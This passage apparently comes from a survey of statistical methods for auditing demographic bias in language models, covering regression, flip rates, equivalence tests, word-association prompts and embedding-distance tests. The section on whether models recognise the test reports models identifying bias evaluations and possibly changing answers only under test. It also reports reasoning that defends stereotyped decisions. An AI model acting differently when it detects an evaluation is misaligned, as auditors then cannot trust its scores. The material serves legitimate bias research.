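Such reversals occur in practice. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign one of five priority levels to emergency calls. In several scenarios, details about the people involved had effects in opposite directions. Free-text answers have no score like these priority levels, but researchers can compare them by the distance between their embeddings.

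### Mixed-effects regression

Suppose an audit pairs each of 12 applications with each of 40 names, giving 480 scores. These scores are not independent evidence about race, because a name can affect all 12 of its scores for an unrelated reason. For example, a model may give lower scores to a name shared with a notorious person. A t-test on the 480 scores would count this one effect as 12 separate pieces of evidence of racial bias.

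Mixed-effects regression separates the average effect of a group (the fixed effect) from variation between individual names, applications or questions (the random effects). Researchers can then compare the gap between groups with the usual variation between names within a group.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used this method on Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 70 decision questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, with "yes" always the better outcome for the person. They filled each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they took the probability p of "yes" and converted it to log odds, y = log(p/(1 − p)). They then fitted

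$$y=X\beta+Zu+\varepsilon$$

Here X contains the person's age, gender and race, and β contains their average effects. Z identifies the question, and u describes how the answers and the effects of age, gender and race vary between questions. The last term, ε, is the remaining noise. Log odds make an advantage easier to detect when the model already says "yes" 95 per cent of the time, because the probability can then rise by at most five percentage points.

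Each effect in β is a discrimination score relative to a White man aged 60. A score of 1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 73 per cent. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups, and it disfavoured people over 60. When only names indicated race and gender, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or instructing it to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 54 per cent.

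*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a more recent audit, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found much smaller effects. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

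The study used 12 applications for each of the three areas and 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. The ranked applications usually differed in quality, to make the purpose of the test less obvious. When the four differed only in the applicant's race or only in a hobby, the models always tied them. The regression included random effects for the application, the name and the group of four.

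None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. Black applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring (95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending result has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002, so it would have been significant in a study of lending alone. The audit found no penalty for Black applicants and weak evidence of a very small advantage.

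Researchers have to decide which other variables to include in the regression. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit with Japanese names, adjusted for name length because female names tend to be shorter. Without this adjustment, an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of gender. But if a model uses length to recognise women's names, the adjustment may also remove part of the gender bias from the estimate.

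### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. On average, two runs on the same patient disagreed 8.7 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for sending the patient to intensive care (2.2 per cent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9 per cent). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

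Many audits report the flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when the demographic group changes. *When Names Change Verdicts*, for example, tests whether swapping irrelevant details changes a decision, and reports a demographic bias of 2.2 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

Suppose that a model says "yes" to a patient with probability p_A in one version and p_B in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

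$$\tfrac12\left[2p_A(1-p_A)+2p_B(1-p_B)\right]+(p_A-p_B)^2$$

The first part is the average rate at which the model disagrees with itself, which they call the instability floor. Only the second part, the squared difference, comes from the group. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the floor is 49 per cent and the flip rate is 50 per cent. A bias of 10 percentage points therefore adds one percentage point to the flip rate, which an audit could easily miss.

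McNemar's test avoids this problem because it uses the direction of the changes. In the example with 400 applications, the flip rate of 10 per cent could be entirely due to randomness. The evidence of bias is that 27 changes favoured A and only 13 favoured B. The test is valid with one answer per version, but it can miss bias that favours A on some applications and B on others.

Repeating each prompt and combining the answers reduces noise. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, taking the majority of five answers removed 39 per cent of the instability. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero made answers consistent in three of the four models they ran themselves, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave different answers to the same prompt. Repetition can't replace a wider range of cases, since ten answers about each of 40 applications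 don't show how the model treats other applications.

### Many comparisons

Audits often compare several groups across many models and outcomes. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had 17 models, run in 24 configurations, rate patients' pain and decide on opioid treatment. They presented each case with eight combinations of race and sex and compared the other seven with a White man, which gave 1,386 comparisons in their main study.

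With this many tests, the Bonferroni and Holm corrections become very strict. Young and Matthews therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, for the study as a whole. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

The k lowest p-values are then significant. Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and none was significant after the correction.

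The result depends on which tests are corrected together. When Young and Matthews instead applied Holm's correction to each set of seven comparisons within one configuration and outcome, six comparisons were significant. All six favoured Black patients, with slightly higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of opioids. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of library services, corrected for nine tests at a time, separately for each setting and characteristic. Correcting within small sets keeps more power, but some false positives are likely across hundreds of sets.

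Almost half of the 1,386 comparisons used only six medical cases. With six cases, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, because six differences have only 64 possible combinations of signs. Those comparisons could not have been significant after either correction, however biased the model was. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the other comparisons, which used 50 cases.

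### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test can show that any gap between two groups is smaller than a chosen margin, which a non-significant result cannot show. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the gap is above the margin's lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

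In the example with 400 pairs, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.9 to 6.1. The gap is therefore equivalent to zero within a margin of 10 points but not within a margin of 5. It is also significantly different from zero, and both results can hold because a real gap can be smaller than the margin.

The result then depends on the margin. Young and Matthews used one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change in a patient's pain that doctors consider important. They acknowledge this is generous for a study of bias, so they also tried smaller margins. In the 50-case set, 237 of the 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. Their conclusions about opioids are weaker. Nine of the 238 differences in how often the models offered opioids could not be shown to be within 10 percentage points of zero. Many of the models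 offered opioids to nearly every patient, which left little room for a difference.

*Relative Bias* (2025) sets the margin from the variation among other models, so the margin is wider when those models differ more. A model passes if its average bias score is within that margin of theirs. The test can identify an unusual model, but it can't show that a model is fair, because all the models may share the same bias.

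Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the size of the effects in the earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, they narrowly ruled out a rating difference as large as the published 0.090 points, with a limit of 0.084. After adding 12,000 ranked applications to the original sample, they also ruled out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but they had too little data to do so in lending and triage.

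They also tested whether their method could detect bias by planting known gaps in the triage rankings. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. Its estimates for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, roughly the size of the effects in dispute, were not distinguishable from zero.

### How many pairs a small gap needs

For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80 per cent power, the number of pairs needed to detect a gap Δ is approximately

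$$n=\left(\frac{2.80\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. The table assumes that the model accepts about half of all applications and that its two decisions differ in 10 per cent of pairs, as in the earlier example.

| Gap in percentage points | Pairs needed | Applications per group without pairing |
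|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 7,800 | 39,000 |

With 400 pairs, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 4.4 points, so the 3.5-point gap in the example reached significance partly by luck. Detecting a gap half as large equally often requires four times as many pairs.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants, four for each of 6,006 job postings. Under the same assumptions, this would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.6 points if all the pairs were independent. If a model treated all four pairs for a posting identically, the smallest detectable gap would double to about 1.1 points.

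### Changes of wording and format

A confidence interval from an audit with one prompt does not reflect how much the result might change with another prompt. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in several styles, including a formal list, a sloppy message with typing errors and an emotional plea. The direction of the discrimination stayed the same, but its size varied and was largest with emotional language. The variation between styles was comparable to the variation between their methods for reducing discrimination.

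In other studies, the conclusion changed. Karvonen and Marks found clear hiring bias only when the prompt included details about a real company. Young and Matthews cite Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which different ways of signalling the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The choice of signal could change a researcher's conclusions about both the size and the direction of the bias.

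Names cause a similar problem. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews used two names per group, and Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of this difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. Researchers who used Greg Baker as their only White man could have mistaken the effect of his name for a racial difference. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reduces this risk by using 40 first names for each of eight groups.

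The order of the applications can matter as much as the names on them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests, being listed first gave an application an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference between these effects was not significant, so the evidence supports their claim that the effect of format can be as large as demographic effects, but not that it is larger.

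Vohra and Ravikiran found no real effect of rewording the instructions, although their first results appeared to show a large one. With one new wording, applications with Black names got an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for those with White names. But an error in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the change in average rating differed between the groups by −0.01.

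Researchers can treat prompt wordings the same way as names, using many of them and including wording as a random effect. The confidence interval then accounts for variation between wordings. Two or three wordings are too few for this, just as two or three names are too few to represent a group.

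## Word association tests given to chat models

Most companies don't release the vectors inside their chat models, so outside researchers can't run WEAT on those models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the association test into a prompt. Their LLM Word Association Test gives a model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and tells it to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

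### From a reply to a score

Let s_a and s_b be the two names (or other group words), and let X_a and X_b be the sets of words that the stereotype links with each. N(s, X) is the number of words from X that the model pairs with s. The score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, −1 means that every pairing reverses it, and 0 means no link.

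In one test, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after fourteen school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five of the seven arts and humanities subjects, including music and literature, and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, including physics and engineering. It used each word seven times, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The paper's example doesn't follow its formula. In the example, a model writes "Julia" after three of seven wedding words and "Ben" after six of seven office words. Bai and colleagues give the score as 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29, dividing by the number of words in each set. The formula divides by the number of words each name received. Julia received four and Ben ten, so the score should be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35 under the formula.

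The gap is larger when a model rarely uses one of the names. If it writes "Julia" after a single wedding word and "Ben" after the other thirteen, the formula gives 0.54, but dividing by the size of each set gives 0.14. If it writes "Ben" every time, the formula is undefined. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe the version that divides by set size, which avoids both problems.

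### Results and the contrast with explicit questions

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Llama. They took 21 stereotypes from research on people: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age and weight. The average score was significantly above zero, and 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared; the exceptions were the tests with Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

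The overall t statistic of 76 is calculated as if the 33,600 replies were independent, but they come from eight models and reuse many of the same words. The consistency across models is better evidence than the p-value.

Race produced the highest scores. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Scores were lower when the prompt used names of African origin instead of the word "black", so part of the effect may come from other meanings of "black", such as darkness and mourning.

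GPT-4 showed little bias on explicit questions. When a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. It also treated groups almost equally on Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decision questions. Bai and colleagues ran these explicit tests only on GPT-4, so their evidence for the contrast comes from one model.

Later studies found the same contrast in other models, though not for every group. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models pair "transgender" and "cisgender" with positive and negative words in English and Spanish. Most scores showed that the models linked "transgender" with the negative words, but the same models showed no bias when asked directly.

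In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to ten models, either by stating that one writes in dialect and the other in standard German or by showing a sample of each person's writing. All ten models were biased against the dialect writers in both versions, and naming the dialect made the bias stronger. Developers may have trained models to avoid open prejudice about race and gender but overlooked dialect.

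### Whether the forced choice creates the association

The model has to match "office" with either Julia or Ben because the prompt doesn't allow "neither", which is a reasonable answer. This could inflate the score in two ways.

A chat model can get a high bias score by turning slight preferences into consistent choices. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped name a probability of 51 per cent after every word. If it always writes the more probable name, its score is 1, but if it picks names according to their probabilities, its score averages 0.02. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, checked the probabilities in GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model and reported confidence of about 0.8 to 0.9 in stereotyped pairings, so slight preferences can't explain those two models' high scores.

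The list itself can also suggest a pattern. When half the words are pleasant, half are unpleasant and there are two labels, sorting the words by pleasantness is an obvious way to do the task. A model that does this makes only one choice, which label gets the pleasant words, and applies it to the whole list. A single score of 1 from sixteen words is therefore not evidence of sixteen biased judgements. The average over many replies can still reveal a preference, because a model that made the choice at random would score 1 and −1 equally often and average zero.

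Apsel and Jones showed that the test also produces associations for words unrelated to social groups. They used neutral verbs that usually appear with either good things, such as "restore" (peace, health), or bad things, such as "cause" (damage, illness). When asked to rate the verbs directly, the models gave both kinds similar ratings, although with only four verbs of each kind this comparison had little statistical power. In the association test, the models paired verbs like "restore" with pleasant words significantly more often. A positive score can therefore come from the words that usually appear near a word in ordinary text, without any judgement about a group of people.

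Bai and colleagues found that comparing people also affects models' decisions. In their second test, a model writes short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, then assigns one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. Most models made stereotypical assignments. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it was given one person at a time and answered yes or no. Its yes-to-no ratio was 91 per cent for women studying science and 100 per cent for women studying humanities.

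Hirsch and colleagues had models give a medical appointment to one of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology, and several favoured the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health care. Adding equally urgent symptoms to both profiles reduced these preferences but did not remove them. The models apparently relied more on identity when they had little other information, as in a word association test.

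### Separating refusals from answers

A test can avoid forcing stereotypes by having correct answers. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) stays closer to the human test, in which people sort words into categories that share a key. Each prompt contains one word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". A career word belongs with whichever pairing contains "Career". The pairings match the stereotype in congruent trials and have the genders swapped in incongruent ones. An unbiased model can get every answer right in both kinds of trial.

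The measure of bias is the gap in accuracy:

$$\Delta P=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{congruent})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{incongruent})$$

Refusals can distort the gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent prompts. Suppose a model sorts all 80 congruent words correctly, refuses 8 of the 80 incongruent prompts and sorts the other 72 correctly. Counting refusals as errors gives a gap of 0.10, even though the model never chose a wrong pairing.

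Cohen and Kincaid therefore fitted two mixed-effects regressions. The first predicts whether the model gives a valid answer, and the second predicts whether a valid answer is correct. Both have the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_{\text{block, model, domain}}+u_{\text{item}}$$

The probability of a valid (or correct) answer is p. The β terms let p differ between congruent and incongruent trials, between models, and between the career and science tests. The item effect u accounts for words that are difficult in every condition, so a few such words have less influence on the result.

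In the regression for valid answers, the item effects had a standard deviation of about 2 on the log-odds scale. If models failed to answer a typical word 1 per cent of the time, they would fail about 7 per cent of the time on a word one standard deviation harder. But models gave valid answers to more than 98 per cent of all prompts, with no clear difference between congruent and incongruent trials, so separating refusals mattered little for these results.

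The table gives the accuracy gaps with 95 per cent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals:

| Model | Career and family | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Each gap comes from only 160 of the study's 960 trials, 80 congruent and 80 incongruent. Claude's gap of 0.086 corresponds to about seven extra errors in 80 incongruent trials, Gemini's 0.017 to one or two, and GPT-5's 0.004 to less than one. The career test clearly separates Claude from GPT-5, but not Gemini from GPT-5.

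GPT-5's interval looks more precise than the data justify. Even 80 incongruent trials with no errors could not, on their own, rule out an error rate of 3 per cent, so the upper limit of 0.017 must depend partly on the regression's assumptions.

As a check, Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels "congruent" and "incongruent" among the trials for each model and test without changing the words, then refitted the regression. Claude's career gap fell from 0.086 to about 0.004, so the original gap depended on how the genders and categories were paired. The check can't show whether the gap would persist with a different prompt, because Cohen and Kincaid did not vary the wording.

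### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) uses the length of this text in place of a person's reaction time, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

Lee and Lai's prompt lists all the words for two groups and two categories, then states a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model applies the rule to one name, such as "Steve". In the incompatible condition, the rule reverses the stereotype. They ran the ten original WEATs this way on five models, with 20 versions of the prompt.

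The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) for four of the ten tests. A positive number means the model wrote more reasoning when the rule went against the usual association.

| Model | Flowers, insects, pleasantness | Race, pleasantness | Gender, career, family | Mental, physical illness, permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
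| gpt-oss-20b | 1.02 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.24 | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.20 |

In the career test, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 177 tokens when the rule matched the stereotype and 209 when the rule reversed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 280 and 213, so it used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It did the same in all the tests on race and gender and in the one on illness, but not in the tests on flowers, musical instruments or age.

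Lee and Lai left refusals out of these figures. Claude refused 21 per cent of all prompts, and 84 per cent of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 6 per cent, and 85 per cent of its refusals came when the rule reversed the stereotype. A model that refuses mainly one kind of pairing treats groups differently, so a study that analyses only valid answers should report refusals separately, as the two-stage method does.

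The p-values probably make the differences in length look more certain than they are, because the regression has a random effect for the wording of the prompt but none for the name, and the career test uses only 16 names. OpenAI also reports reasoning tokens for o3-mini in multiples of 64, so the model's average difference of 29 tokens on the career test is less than half of one 64-token increment.

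Longer reasoning is also hard to interpret. *The First Impression Problem* found that models reason for longer when their first guess conflicts with their later reasoning. This would explain why a rule linking insects with pleasant words takes more tokens, and a rule linking women with careers could cause the same conflict. But Claude's longer reasoning about stereotyped rules could come from objections to the rule, so extra tokens can reflect either a stereotyped association or an objection to one.

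The length of the reasoning text may not reflect the work needed to reach an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning text barely reduced a model's performance. Lee and Lai's measure reliably shows that models respond differently to the two rules, but it is weaker evidence that one rule is harder for them.

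### What reasoning does to association scores

Apsel and Jones ran Bai and colleagues' test with and without reasoning, using 15 of the stereotypes. In Claude and Gemini they switched the reasoning setting on and off, and they asked Llama to think step by step. For OpenAI they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table gives the average scores:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
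|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Without reasoning, newer models still showed the associations that Bai and colleagues found in 2024. Reasoning reduced Claude's score by more than two thirds, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The Claude result is better evidence that reasoning can lower the score than the comparison between GPT-4.1 and o3, because those two models may differ in other ways.

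Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, and almost no effect on the stereotypes about skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones point out that the words "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses that don't concern people. Reasoning also did not significantly change the scores for neutral verbs such as "restore" and "cause".

Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply the values they learned about social groups. If reasoning simply made models rely less on word associations, the scores for the verbs should have fallen too. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning text, so they can't tell whether a model starts with a stereotyped answer and corrects it or avoids the stereotype from the beginning.

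Jia and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 24 sets of medical stereotypes, such as one linking Black patients with "non-compliant". DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model. They describe this as no significant reduction, although the 0.15 difference would be about five standard errors if the 1,200 replies from each model were independent. They also found reasoning that justified biased decisions with plausible medical explanations, so a model can have a lower average score even if its reasoning defends a stereotype in some cases.

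### Whether models recognise the test

According to *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), psychologists consider it essential that people taking an implicit test don't know what it measures. Models' training text may contain material about the Implicit Association Test, including its word lists.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the test. "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, 7 times in DeepSeek-R1's, and never in gpt-oss-20b's or Qwen3's. Lee and Lai also found that 88 per cent of Claude's reasoning discussed whether the task was about bias, compared with less than 4 per cent for the other models they could examine. Recognition doesn't fully explain Claude's reversed results, because Claude mentioned the test more often when the rule reversed the stereotype but wrote more when the rule matched it.

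GPT-4 had seemed much worse at recognising the problem in 2024. When Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own answers, it mostly failed to identify the bias. None of the eight models they tested refused the word association test, though they refused about 20 per cent of the decision tests.

A model that recognises the test could change its answers without changing how it treats people in other tasks. Jia and colleagues found that a single instruction to be fair and impartial reduced a DeepSeek model's score for patients' race from 0.945 to 0.048. The instruction could not have changed what the model had learned, so the score also depends on how the model interprets the task. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low bias in other tasks if the model mentions the test in its reasoning.

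A model is less likely to recognize a test that uses unfamiliar word lists. Hirsch and colleagues wrote theirs with transgender people, and Bui and colleagues drew theirs from research on how Germans perceive dialects. Both studies found bias in recent models, including GPT-5 Mini in the dialect study. Recognition may hide bias on better-known tests, but developers may also have done less to prevent prejudice against these groups.

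### The comparison with people

Psychologists disagree about how much the human test reveals about an individual. People who take it twice often get different scores, and the two scores typically correlate at about 0.5. A review led by Greenwald in 2009 found an average correlation of about 0.27 between scores and behaviour. In 2013, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found a correlation of about 0.15. Defenders of the test argue that even a weak effect matters when it influences many decisions.

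In the traditional interpretation, the score measures unconscious attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to express. Apsel and Jones describe an alternative that has gained support over the last decade, in which the score reflects associations that people absorb from their surroundings, whatever they believe. On this view, a high score is not necessarily a sign of personal prejudice. The alternative fits language models better because they learn from patterns in text, and it does not require assuming that they have hidden attitudes.

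The low reliability of individual human scores is less of a problem for models, because researchers can repeat a prompt hundreds of times and average the results. But repetition can't show that the score measures the same thing in models as in people. In the dialect study, the models linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness, although Germans tend to see them as friendly.

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with human ones. The human test depends on small differences in response speed, which people find hard to control, whereas a chat model's associations are explicit in its answers. If a person wrote "black" after every unpleasant word on a list, we would probably call that explicit bias. In Bai and colleagues' test, "implicit" means only that the prompt doesn't ask for an opinion about a group.

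The evidence that these scores predict a model's decisions is also mixed. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association test and a matching decision task in the same prompt. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. But the two tasks were deliberately similar, and GPT-4 had its own word pairings in its context when it made the decision.

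Jia and colleagues used the same approach in medicine. In their results, stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory choices, although their abstract reports the opposite. For gender, each one-point rise in the association score lowered the odds of a discriminatory decision by a factor of about 18. They suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training while subtler bias does not. A reversed label in the data could also produce an effect this strong, and checking the individual replies would show which explanation is right.

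## Testing the embedding distance between whole answers

Bias can also appear in a page of career advice, which contains no score or decision to test. Researchers can study such text by asking a model the same question many times about John and many times about Amy, converting every answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, and testing whether the two sets of vectors differ. This method combines the distance measures from research on word vectors with the significance tests from audits of decisions.

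### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a general version of this test, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It can test any change to a prompt and needs only the model's answers:

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed prompt.
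2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two original answers. This set of similarities, P₀, shows how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every original answer and every new answer. This set is P₁.
4. Measure how much the distributions of P₀ and P₁ differ.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

With 20 answers to each prompt, P₀ contains 190 similarities and P₁ contains 400. If the change has no effect, the new answers should resemble the original ones about as much as the original ones resemble each other.

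For step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}=\frac12\sum_b P_0(b)\log\frac{P_0(b)}{M(b)}+\frac12\sum_b P_1(b)\log\frac{P_1(b)}{M(b)}$$

Here, b is a range of similarities, P₀(b) and P₁(b) are the shares of each set that fall in that range, and M(b) is the average of the two shares. Suppose 80 per cent of the similarities in P₀ are above 0.9, but only 40 per cent of those in P₁ are. With these two ranges (above and below 0.9) and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.09. It would be 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

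In step 5, a program pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of k, and recalculates the similarities and the divergence for each split. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, whose divergence is at least as large as the one observed. The divergence is the effect size. Even two samples of answers to the same prompt differ a little, so the divergence is almost never zero, and a value of 0.2 may be due to chance alone.

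### Why the test reshuffles answers

In an earlier preprint, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), Rauba and colleagues reshuffled the similarities instead of the answers. That isn't valid, because similarities that involve the same answer aren't independent.

Suppose that one of 20 original answers is a refusal, unlike all the others. It produces 19 low similarities in P₀, a tenth of that set, and 20 in P₁, a twentieth. Reshuffling the similarities treats these 39 values as independent, so their concentration in P₀ looks like evidence that the prompt matters, even though they all come from one answer. Reshuffling whole answers keeps the 39 values together. With 20 answers to each prompt, the gap between the averages of P₀ and P₁ can vary by chance about 2.5 times as much as it does when the similarities are reshuffled, so reshuffling similarities would cause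 many false positives.

### Results for roles and patients

None of the case studies isolates the effect of a person's gender or race. In the closest one, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. The table gives the divergence for some of the eight roles, measured with three embedding models (Ada, Jasper and Kalm). Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

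| Role | GPT-4, Ada | GPT-3.5, Ada | GPT-3.5, Jasper | GPT-3.5, Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.02* |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.35* |

With Ada embeddings, no medical role had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while 5 of the 8 results for other roles were significant. Across seven smaller models, 7 of 28 results for medical roles and 6 of 28 for other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more robust.

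This conclusion does not hold with other embedding models. With Jasper, Kalm and a fourth model, Stella, all eight roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5. Using energy distance, described below, instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also made all eight significant. The medical roles probably did change the answers slightly, and the original test failed to detect it. Effect sizes are more informative than p-values here, since "child" and "comedian" had much larger effects than the medical roles with all three alternative embedding models. But effect sizes from different embedding models aren't comparable. A divergence of 0.20 was not significant with Ada, while 0.03 was significant with Jasper.

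Long prompts made changes harder to detect. None of the eight roles had a significant effect when the prompt was 800 or 900 tokens long, so an audit that uses full résumés could miss a shift that it would find with short descriptions.

In another case study, models recommended treatment to prevent heart disease. A good model changes its advice when a relevant detail changes, such as the patient's cholesterol level, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as the patient's name. Phi-3 was the best model if the user would accept a significant shift from at most 1 per cent of irrelevant changes, and Mistral-7B was the best if the limit was 5 per cent. The results combine names with other irrelevant details, so they don't show whether any model treated patients differently because of their names.

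### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Statisticians have two standard measures of the distance between samples. Let X and X′ be the vectors of two independent answers to one prompt, and Y and Y′ those of two answers to the other. With E for the average, the energy distance is

$$D=2\,E\|X-Y\|-E\|X-X'\|-E\|Y-Y'\|$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which replaces distances with a similarity function k, called a kernel:

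$$\text{MMD}^2=E\,k(X,X')+E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,E\,k(X,Y)$$

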